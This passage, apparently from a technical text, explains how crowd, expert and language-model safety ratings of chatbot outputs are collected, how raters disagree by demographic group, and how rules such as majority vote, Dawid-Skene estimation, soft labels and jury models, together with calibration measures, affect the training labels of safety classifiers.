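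Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show whether a disagreement is due to chance or a real division of opinion. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more ratings per item, using conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. It divided these conversations into two datasets.

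| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety criteria | 24 | 16 |
| Conversations per rater | Some | All |

Aroyo and colleagues removed DICES-350 raters who had, for example, worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The 104 who remained were 57 women and 47 men. By race or ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z, and the rest were millennials or older.

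Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements. A "yes" to any safety question made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was "unsure". Just over 60% of the verdicts in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

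This rule makes the overall verdict sensitive to occasional mistakes. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions about harmless replies, and these errors were independent, 28% of those replies would receive at least one false "yes" across the 16 questions. Two raters can also agree on "unsafe" for unrelated reasons, for example if one objects to bias and the other to a product endorsement.

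The ranking of racial and ethnic groups by internal agreement depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups. White raters had the highest average share choosing their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters had the lowest. The rankings probably differ because the second measure isn't corrected for chance. A group that seldom answers "unsafe" will score well on it even if its members flag different conversations.

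In-house safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled every conversation in DICES-350. One expert gave each label and a panel of five checked it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations, with the experts choosing "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% and the reverse in 4%. If the expert labels are correct, a majority of about a hundred raters missed a hazard in those 30%. But the crowd may instead have applied a different standard, since the experts knew the guidelines much better.

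Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* that a small panel can easily hide disagreement. They collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations, and in about a quarter of them the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly equal, with 15 to 25 on each side. Three raters chosen at random would still all agree about one time in four on an evenly split conversation.

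### Who called what unsafe

The lynching conversation is one of the 350. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations, a few gaps this large could arise by chance.

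The subject makes a real difference between racial groups plausible, and Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters are responding to generations of racist violence. The published percentages also imply that 36 of the 56 Asian, Latine and multiracial raters (64%) called the reply unsafe, so in this case the White raters differed from the others.

Homan and colleagues analysed about 101,000 overall verdicts by 252 people on 1,340 conversations to find out whether such gaps between groups persist across conversations. Their multilevel model estimates the differences between groups together with how strict each rater is and how risky each conversation is. This avoids counting hundreds of verdicts from one strict person as independent evidence, as a plain comparison of group averages would. The model is Bayesian, so each estimate has a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true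 value with 95% probability if the model is right.

The table gives results from the version in which each characteristic acts separately. A ratio above 1 means that a group gave more "unsafe" verdicts than its comparison group.

| Raters | Compared with | Ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous | White | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latine | White | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
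| Black | White | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian | White | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women | Men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Older (trend across age groups) | Younger | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, but the true odds ratios are probably further from 1. They fitted a probit model, which is based on the normal distribution, and exponentiating its coefficients doesn't give odds ratios. This doesn't affect the direction of each difference or whether its interval includes 1.

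The South Asian figure is the largest, but it may partly reflect which country the raters lived in. Two of the three rounds of data collection recruited raters in both India and the US, and the model includes no variable for country.

Older raters gave fewer "unsafe" verdicts overall, although one passage in the paper states the opposite. But on the lynching conversation, 67% of raters from Generation X or older called the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z raters. A group's average strictness therefore does not reliably predict its verdict on a particular conversation.

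Homan and colleagues also fitted models in which the effect of race or ethnicity could vary with gender, age and education. They conclude that race has little effect by itself and matters mainly in combination with other characteristics. The clearest example is East Asian women, who gave fewer "unsafe" verdicts than East Asian men, whereas White women gave somewhat more than White men. The ratio for this reversal is 0.47, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.93.

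The claim that race matters little by itself is less convincing. In the model with combinations, the figure for "South Asian" applies only to the baseline group of college-educated men in the first round of data collection. The simpler model estimates the overall differences, and three of the five racial or ethnic differences in the table have intervals that exclude 1. Adding the combinations improved predictions only slightly, and both models explained about 60% of the variation in verdicts.

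Some of the most striking results are based on ten Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts rated benign to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 for White raters. Indigenous raters without a college education appeared especially strict, with a ratio of 3.12, but its interval of 0.79 to 15.71 is compatible with no effect.

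Individuals also differed widely within each group. In the model behind the table, a rater one standard deviation stricter than others of the same background had a ratio of 2.46, which exceeds the gap between women and men or between Black and White raters. A balanced panel is more likely to include a range of views, but a few people from each group can't represent everyone in it.

### Harm in generated images

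Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) studied similar questions about images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They recruited 630 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw 50 of 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image a model generated from it, and gave each pair two scores from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), one for how harmful they found it themselves and one for how harmful they thought others would find it.

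On the personal question, the probability that a woman scored higher than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater scored higher than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In both comparisons, the groups' scores overlap heavily. The p-value for gender was below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference. But the p-value may overstate the certainty, because Rastogi and colleagues describe no adjustment for each person supplying 50 scores. They also give no confidence intervals for the probabilities.

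They also list greater sensitivity among Generation Z as a key finding. But on the personal question, the probability that someone from Generation Z scored higher than someone from Generation X was only 0.503, and the average scores were 0.97 and 0.96.

The wording of the question changed scores by at least as much as some of these groups differed. When raters were asked about harm to others instead of harm to themselves, men's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.24 and women's from 1.08 to 1.33. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters shrank from 0.43 to 0.20. If raters are asked only whether an image is harmful, each has to choose which of the two questions to answer, so some apparent differences in values may come from ambiguous wording. Alternatively, people may really differ in what offends them but make similar guesses about what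 offends others.

Agreement was low throughout, with an average inter-rater reliability of 0.25 and only 0.33 within the most cohesive demographic group. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. Black raters from Generation Z had the highest ratio, 1.38, followed by Black millennials at 1.29, and both results remained significant after a correction for testing many groups. Black raters as a whole had a ratio of only 1.12, so grouping raters by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of the pattern.

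The disagreement with experts was the reverse of that in DICES. For a quarter of the images, most of the five experts chose safe but the wider group chose unsafe, most often when the images reflected stereotypes or bias. Rastogi and colleagues see this as a possible gap in the experts' policy and suggest that images are open to more interpretations than text.

The choice of images may explain some of the reversal. The pairs came from a public contest in which participants submitted images they considered unsafe, and the researchers gave priority to pairs that divided the experts or on which the experts disagreed with the participant. As a result, no more than two of the five experts had said "unsafe" about 759 of the 1,000 pairs (76%), compared with 47% in the full contest data. The sample therefore gave the wider group many more chances to be stricter than the experts than to be more lenient.

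### Inferring a rater's rule

Demographic comparisons show which people disagree, but not what in a conversation divides them. Oesterling and colleagues try to find that out from the labels alone. For each rater, they fit an Annotator Policy Model, a short rule that predicts that rater's verdicts.

The first step is to build a list of concepts. GPT-4o picks out the words and phrases in BeaverTails texts that bear on safety. A program then removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, for example merging "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", which leaves 483 concepts. Another program marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. These marks record only whether a concept is present, so the rater's rule has to determine whether it is harmful.

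Next they fit the rule, which takes one of two forms. One form adds up points for the concepts present and predicts "unsafe" above a threshold. The other is a list of combinations, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it names a drug and a dose". Both forms predict "safe" by default, and concepts can only count toward "unsafe". Finally, they compare two raters by listing the concepts or combinations that appear in only one of the two rules.

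Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as raters. They reported accuracy above 80%, but on BeaverTails material about drugs and weapons it ranged from 71% to 83%, and only three of the five models reached 80%. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, accuracy ranged from 74% to 80%. The lists of combinations caught only 47% to 78% of the texts the raters called unsafe.

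Pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts, while the rule fitted to each rater got 17% to 29% of that rater's verdicts wrong. A difference between two rules could therefore come from poor fit rather than a difference between the raters.

Two further tests gave more direct support. Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered both instructions. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts a rule had identified. The rater's verdict on the edited text matched the rule's prediction in most cases, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

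For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts that describe behaviour, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. They compared each person's rule with one fitted to the expert labels and found three patterns. Some people judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Others considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, perhaps because these invite the user to continue. The researchers classify the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as signs of an ambiguous policy.

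They also fitted rules to the majority verdicts of demographic groups, which is how they found the generational difference over the flat-Earth conversation. In another case, a reply suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters called it unsafe while raters with a high-school education or less called it safe. They describe these differences without claiming that belonging to a group causes the verdict.

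The rules can't establish why someone gave a verdict, a limitation that Oesterling and colleagues list. A person whose rule is "unsafe if the user expresses hatred" may have forgotten to judge only the reply, or may believe that a chatbot should end such conversations. Both explanations produce the same labels, but the first calls for training the rater and the second for discussing the policy. Similarly, the college-educated raters may have cared more about caution or only estimated the medical risk differently.

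A rule may identify the wrong feature of the text, because with only 350 conversations, several combinations of features can fit equally well. Some rules that seemed unique to one group described, in different terms, conversations that both groups had flagged. The analysis also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some rules may reflect careless rating.

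Asking raters for their reasons would help, but Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often misreport how they reached a decision. A team could instead repeat the instruction to judge only the reply and collect new verdicts. Raters who then switch to "safe" had probably misread the task. Those who still say "unsafe" and can state the instruction correctly more likely disagree with the policy.

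### Error to remove or information to keep

Researchers have traditionally seen disagreement as a defect in the data. The best argument for this view is that the developer who writes a safety policy is answerable for it, so the cost model should apply that policy regardless of who labeled the data. If the policy forbids instructions for making a weapon, a rater who labels them safe is wrong, even if the rater's judgment is sincere.

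Much disagreement also comes from raters who have no settled opinion. In the study of 990 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues had 19 people rate again after four months. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. A majority of raters can also be wrong. In the earlier dosage example, nine out of ten raters passed dangerous medical advice because they didn't know it was dangerous, and recording that as a 90% "safe" opinion would keep their error in the training data.

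One reason to keep disagreement in the data is that the reference verdict is also somebody's judgment. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES on the view that safety depends on social and cultural setting, so a single "true" label can hide the views of people the system will affect. Some of those people know things the experts don't. A doctor is better placed than a layperson to recognise a dangerous dose, but someone whose family has lived with the threat of racist violence may be better placed to judge how a joke about lynching affects people. A near-even split among raters is also useful to the developer, since it may point to a question the policy leaves open.

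Each argument is sound for some items. A label that contradicts a policy's clear answer is an error under that policy, though many such labels may be a reason to change the policy. When the policy gives no clear answer, there is no correct label to compare against. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) accordingly recommends reducing noise through good labelling methods and using the disagreement that remains in training and evaluation.

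Filtering out noise can also remove sincere opinions, a problem that arises with the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms too. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by finding those who disagreed with others unusually often. This test would also flag a careful rater with a rare view, so they inspected each flagged rater's answers before excluding anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in DICES from mistakes and poor task design. None of these studies measured how much of the disagreement came from each source.

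A project loses little by storing every individual rating, along with the instructions the rater saw, because it can still train on a single verdict for each reply. If it keeps only that verdict, nobody can later find out that 61 people called a reply unsafe and 35 called it safe, or who they were.

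## Combining several raters' verdicts into one training target

A project that stores every rating still needs a training target for its cost model. Most projects reduce the ratings to one verdict per item, and the rule they use affects the number and kind of mistakes that remain in the training data.

### Majority vote and the one-flag rule

The two simplest rules are majority vote and the one-flag rule, which labels an item unsafe if at least one rater does. Suppose three raters each label all 10,000 outputs in the running example, 500 of which are hazards. Each rater misses 20% of hazards, wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs, and makes errors independently of the others.

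If three raters judge independently, and each misses a hazard with probability 0.2 and wrongly flags a safe output with probability 0.02, the two rules make errors at different rates. Majority vote misses a hazard when at least two raters pass it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The one-flag rule, which labels an output unsafe if any rater flags it, misses a hazard only when all three pass it, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. For a safe output, the probability of a false alarm is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012 under majority vote and 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059 under the one-flag rule.

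| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100 | 190 |
| Majority of three | 52 | 11 |
| One flag among three | 4 | 559 |

The two rules give different labels only to outputs that exactly one rater flags. On average, these are 48 hazards and 547.4 safe outputs, so the one-flag rule adds 547.4/48 = 11.4 false alarms for each missed hazard it avoids. Let the cost ratio R be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed hazard. The one-flag rule does less damage than majority vote if R is above 11.4, and more if R is below it.

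The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common hazards are. If 55% of the outputs were unsafe, as in BeaverTails, the ratio would be about 0.5, so the one-flag rule would be better if a missed hazard were more than about half as bad as a false alarm. If 1% were unsafe, a missed hazard would have to be more than about 59 times as bad. A rule that suits a provocative research dataset may therefore be a poor choice for ordinary traffic.

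Besides majority vote, Kraus and Kroll list two ways to settle disagreements: the raters can discuss them, or a tie-breaker can judge independently. A tie-breaker gives the same labels as a majority of three with fewer ratings, because the third rater judges only the outputs on which the first two disagree. In the example, that is about 530 outputs, for a total of about 20,500 ratings instead of 30,000. Discussion can bring in information that a vote can't, such as one rater's explanation of why a dose is dangerous, but a confident rater can also talk the others out of a correct verdict.

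### Shared blind spots

All these figures are for raters whose errors are independent. The table compares them with the earlier example, in which each rater catches only ten of the 100 dangerous dosage replies but the overall miss rate is still 20%.

| Rule | Missed hazards, independent errors | Missed hazards, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of three | 52 | 98 |
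| Majority of eleven | 6 | 100 |
| One flag among three | 4 | 73 |
| One flag among eleven | 0 | 31 |

Adding raters to a majority vote doesn't correct an error most of them share, whether that is a preference for polite replies or a failure to recognise a dangerous dose. The majority outvotes the occasional rater who does recognise the danger. Extra raters do help the one-flag rule, because any of them might notice the danger, but with eleven raters the rule would also raise about 1,900 false alarms. Adding a single pharmacist would probably help more than adding eight laypeople.

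With the blind spot, the one-flag rule with three raters catches only 25 more hazards than majority vote. It still produces as many extra false alarms as before, so the break-even cost ratio rises from 11.4 to about 22.

### Dawid-Skene estimation

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each rater is, without any reference verdicts. For safety verdicts it works as follows:

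1. Give each item a starting probability of being unsafe, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each rater's miss rate and false-alarm rate, along with the prevalence.
3. Treat the error rates as correct and recalculate each item's probability, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

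Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an item is unsafe start at the prevalence odds, which are 1 to 19 in the running example. A flag from a rater with the example's error rates multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.02 = 40, and a pass multiplies them by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. The probability that an item is unsafe is therefore 8% after one flag and two passes, and 94.5% after two flags and one pass.

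The method works well when some raters make careless mistakes that are unrelated to each other, but badly when a minority consistently holds a different view. Suppose ten raters label 1,000 replies and all agree that 100 are unsafe and 800 are safe. The other 100 are jokes about racial violence, which three raters always call unsafe and seven always call safe.

Each joke starts with a probability of 0.3, so the expected number of unsafe replies is 130. The seven raters passed the jokes, which account for 30 of those 130, so their estimated miss rate is 23%. The other three flagged all the jokes, which account for 70 of the 870 replies presumed safe, so their estimated false-alarm rate is 8%.

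The algorithm then compares two explanations for the votes on each joke. If the joke is unsafe, seven raters all missed it, which has a probability of about 1 in 29,000. If it is safe, three raters all wrongly flagged it, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,900. The second explanation requires fewer errors and is more likely, so the probability that the joke is unsafe falls from 30% to 1%, and after another round it is practically zero. The algorithm finally estimates that the seven raters never err and that the other three wrongly flag 11% of safe replies.

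Dawid-Skene goes wrong here because it assumes that raters err independently given the true label, so it cannot represent a view that three raters share. It would give the same answer whether the three had reacted carelessly to a keyword or were the only doctors on the panel and the disputed replies were about drug doses. It also applies their low reliability scores to other subjects, where their flags now count for less than anyone else's.

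Dawid-Skene also needs many labels from each rater. If 5% of items are hazardous, a rater who labels 20 will see about one hazard, which is far too few to estimate that rater's miss rate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the method with majority vote on four tests, using nine language models as the raters. Three tests covered everyday reasoning, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot replies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

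| Test | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Dawid-Skene made little difference and was slightly worse than a plain vote on MNLI. Kohli attributes this to correlated errors, which can distort the estimated error rates. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy did not help any more than Dawid-Skene did. The best single model beat the panel on three of the four tests, although a team would need reference answers to identify that model in advance.

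### Soft labels

A soft label uses the share of raters who said "unsafe" as the training target. If three of five raters flag a reply, the target is 0.6. A cost model that minimises the logarithmic loss on such targets learns to predict the share, so it can distinguish a reply that three of five raters flag from one that all five flag, whereas majority vote labels both unsafe.

On average, a soft label (the share of raters who flag an item) estimates η̃(x), the probability that a rater flags the item, rather than the probability that the item is unsafe. In the running example with three raters, one flag gives a soft label of 0.33 when the probability that the item is unsafe is 8%, and two flags give 0.67 when that probability is 94.5%. Soft labels therefore need the same correction for error rates as single verdicts do.

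Even a perfectly estimated score of 60% can mean two different things. It may mean that the reply probably breaks the policy but raters are unsure, as when they can't tell whether a chemical procedure would work. In that case, a chemist could supply the one correct label. The score may also mean that 60% of people are sure the reply is unsafe and 40% are sure it isn't. More expertise won't change that split, and somebody has to decide whose judgment counts.

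The lynching conversation in DICES is an example of the second kind. Its soft label would be 0.59, an average that hides the gap between Black and White raters. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a designer usually needs to know who disagrees and why, and that the share of raters who chose each label shows neither.

Having the same people repeat the task a month later can help tell the two meanings of a score apart. The score reflects uncertainty if their answers change, and a real division if each person gives the same answer again. But a cost model trained on the scores alone assigns the same cost to both kinds of reply.

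### Models of individual raters

Gordon and colleagues instead predict how each rater would judge an item and let the designer choose whose predicted judgments count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Most of these people scored about 20 comments, so little is known about any one of them.

Their model borrows a technique from film recommendation. It combines a numerical summary of the comment with one for the rater and one for each group the rater belongs to, such as age band or political affiliation. Because each rater gives only a few scores, the model uses the group summaries to estimate what those scores don't show, and the rater's own summary to account for how that person differs from the group.

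The designer then specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six women and six men. The program fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result and how often the juries reached a different verdict. The composition can change with the subject, so that a comment about an article on women's issues goes to a jury with more women.

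In a trial, 18 moderators of online communities each designed a jury. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and this changed 14% of the verdicts. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one score for everyone.

The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because there was no reference verdict to compare them with. An error of 0.62 is also large when a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Taking the median over many juries protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, it helps less when the model is wrong about most of them in the same way. Whoever picks the jury has great influence over the verdict, but others can at least inspect that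 choice. With majority vote, the makeup of the rating workforce determines the verdict, without anyone having chosen that makeup.

### Giving more weight to the people affected

One option for deciding whose judgment counts is to ask the people a text is about, but a majority vote can easily override them. Suppose a tenth of a project's raters belong to the group that a joke demeans, and 70% of them call the joke unsafe, compared with 36% of the other raters. Overall, only 39% call it unsafe, and 59% of randomly drawn panels of five would include no one from the group.

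Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system for such cases in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using the same toxicity scores as the jury study. One language model reads a text and names the groups it may harm. Another uses raters' demographic details and their answers to a survey about their online experience to predict how each rater would score the text. The system then reports the predicted scores of raters in the targeted group. The argument for relying on these raters is that they would suffer the harm and probably know most about it.

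Information about raters reduced the error in predicting individual scores from 0.88 to 0.69 points and the error in predicting the targeted group's average by 22%. Part of the gain was inevitable because the comparison model had no information about the raters. Survey answers alone helped as much as demographic details alone, so a project may not need to ask raters about characteristics such as sexual orientation.

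The rule suits insults and stereotypes better than other hazards. A bomb recipe has no targeted group, and patients at risk from a wrong dose are not the best judges of doses. Predicting people's opinions is also a weak substitute for asking them.

Projects that can recruit enough people could apply the rule to real votes. With three raters from each of five groups, a project could label an item unsafe whenever at least two of the three raters in any group call it unsafe. If all 15 raters had the running example's error rates and erred independently, this would produce about 56 false alarms and almost no missed hazards. The one-flag rule with the same 15 people would produce about 2,500 false alarms. Requiring two votes from the same group lets that group overrule everyone else but prevents one careless rater from doing so.

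### Language models as raters

Many projects now use language models as raters because they are cheap and fast. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used them to relabel 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, including BeaverTails. The resulting benchmark, GuardZoo, tests guardrails, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Three models from different companies, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged each conversation safe or unsafe and assigned unsafe ones to any of 15 categories. Their shared label became final for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. Trained human annotators labeled the other 12,327 using definitions and examples.

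In the running example, three independent raters would disagree on about 800 of the 10,000 outputs. If experts settled those correctly, only four missed hazards and almost no false alarms would remain. With the dosage blind spot, however, 73 missed hazards would remain, because all three raters would have passed them and no expert would see them.

The agreement rule also guards against false alarms better than against missed hazards. Without human review, a harmless conversation is labelled unsafe only if all three models wrongly judge it unsafe and choose the same categories, whereas a hazardous one is labelled safe if all three overlook the hazard. The models alone set 62% of the labels in the benchmark, which Mo and colleagues call human-annotated, and the paper gives no separate error rate for those labels.

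### What unanimity shows

How much a unanimous verdict is worth depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ̄ between their errors, the standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. The formula describes how much an average of the votes fluctuates, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority verdict. In the dosage example, where the raters' misses have a correlation of 0.77, the three raters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

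The nine models in Kohli's study came from seven developers and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On MNLI they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using only one model from each developer didn't help either.

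*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models. One test used 300 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, and each model had to pick the reply the dataset records as preferred.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
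| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from different companies but had the most similar errors. The published rates imply that all three contradicted the dataset on about 16% of the pairs and all three matched it on about 60%. About one in five of their unanimous answers was therefore wrong by the dataset's standard, compared with one in sixteen if their errors had been independent. Adding the small models made the panel more varied, but with only 300 pairs, the differences in majority accuracy could be due to chance.

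Errors in the dataset could account for much of this correlation. When a recorded preference is wrong, all the judges that pick the better reply count as mistaken together. Suppose three judges make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and a quarter of the recorded preferences are wrong. The judges would then appear 72.5% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.76. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changes the correlation, but they tested a panel of small models that often erred anyway, and the effect is much larger for accurate judges.

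Some of the shared mistakes are still real. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, which makes the reference answer fairly reliable, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On RewardBench, where the three leading models averaged 92% accuracy, Hossain and colleagues found that two of them failed on the same item 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

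Smarter ways of combining votes have had limited success. Hossain and colleagues tried a filter that discounts agreement between judges with similar errors and another that counts only the votes of judges outside a group with a known weakness. The second helped when they planted errors that exploited that weakness, but neither consistently beat a simple vote. In the same experiment, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 as the majority verdicts became less reliable, so a team that monitored only the correlation would have thought its panel was improving.

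Neither study tested the three models that labelled GuardZoo, so the error rate of its unanimous labels is very uncertain. About four of the 20,133 labels would be wrong at the 0.02% rate that independent errors would imply for Kohli's panel, and about 1,800 at the 9.1% he observed. Experts could review 500 randomly chosen unanimous labels to narrow this range. If they found 3% wrong, the standard error of that estimate would be less than one percentage point.

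### Letting the most cautious rater decide

Under the one-flag rule, the most cautious rater decides each item's label. The best argument for it is that few raters may have the knowledge needed to spot a hazard. In the dosage example, three raters catch 27 of the 100 dangerous replies under the one-flag rule but only three under majority vote. Similarly, only one person on a panel may recognise a coded threat against their own community. If the harm would be irreversible, a team may accept far more than 11 false alarms to prevent one miss.

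But the rater who flags the most outputs may also make the most mistakes. If one of the three raters wrongly flags 20% of safe outputs instead of 2%, false alarms under the one-flag rule rise from 559 to about 2,200. The label also depends on how many people rate the output. If every rater has a 2% error rate, a safe output has a 6% chance of a false alarm with three raters and an 18% chance with ten, so a project that collects extra ratings on some items will make those items look more dangerous.

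The false alarms probably affect some people more than others. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which less experienced annotators were more likely to label texts as hate speech. They also cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to find a text in African-American English offensive if they knew that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Annotators who lack that context may therefore flag ordinary speech as abuse.

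The one-flag rule would amplify such a mistake. If one rater in ten wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect, the rule labels 27% of it unsafe with three raters and 65% with ten, while a majority vote of three would label 3% unsafe. A cost model trained on these labels could lead a chatbot to avoid the dialect or refuse the people who use it. A rule meant to protect a minority would then restrict that minority's speech. Nurses who ask about overdoses and novelists who write about crime could lose useful answers in the same way. A single cost ratio doesn't capture how these harms fall on particular groups, because it weights every false alarm equally.

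Most of these problems arise because the flag becomes the final label. A team can instead use a single flag as a reason to review the output. In the running example, at least one of three raters flags about 1,055 of the 10,000 outputs. If experts reviewed those and judged them correctly, the team would remove the one-flag rule's 559 false alarms and still miss only the four hazards that no rater flagged. For a disputed joke or a text in dialect, the reviewers would have to include people who know the community concerned, or they could confirm the original mistake.

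## Calibrating the cost classifier

A cost classifier trained on the combined ratings gives each output a score between 0 and 1. If the score is used as the cost, a limit of 0.01 permits one unsafe output in a hundred only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate as probabilities. For example, one in five of the outputs that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.2 is unsafe.

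### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that is unsafe. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all outputs in the bin) × |average score − share unsafe|

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are hazards.

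| Bin | Outputs | Average score | Hazards predicted | Actual hazards | Share unsafe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.002 | 18 | 90 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Middle | 600 | 0.25 | 150 | 120 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| High | 400 | 0.80 | 320 | 290 | 0.725 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.075 = 0.013, or 1.3%, well below the 10% above which *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes calibration as poor. But the low bin holds five times as many hazards as its scores predict. A team that passed these outputs without review would expect to miss 18 hazards but would miss 90, nearly a fifth of the total. This error adds little to the ECE because the ECE measures absolute gaps, and the gap here is only 0.008, even though the score should have been 0.010. Publishing the predicted and actual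 hazards in each bin would reveal the problem.

Like most researchers in this area, Liu and colleagues use a version of ECE that can hide even more miscalibration. It bins outputs by the classifier's confidence in its verdict, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A score of 0.25 becomes a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.75. If the middle and high groups above fell into one confidence bin, their average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.77. The gap would be zero, even though the scores overstate the risk in both groups.

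Good ranking doesn't imply good calibration either. Dividing every score by ten leaves the outputs in the same order but makes an output that is certain to be hazardous look like a 10% risk. Conversely, a classifier that gave every output in the example a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding hazards.

### Calibrated to the raters

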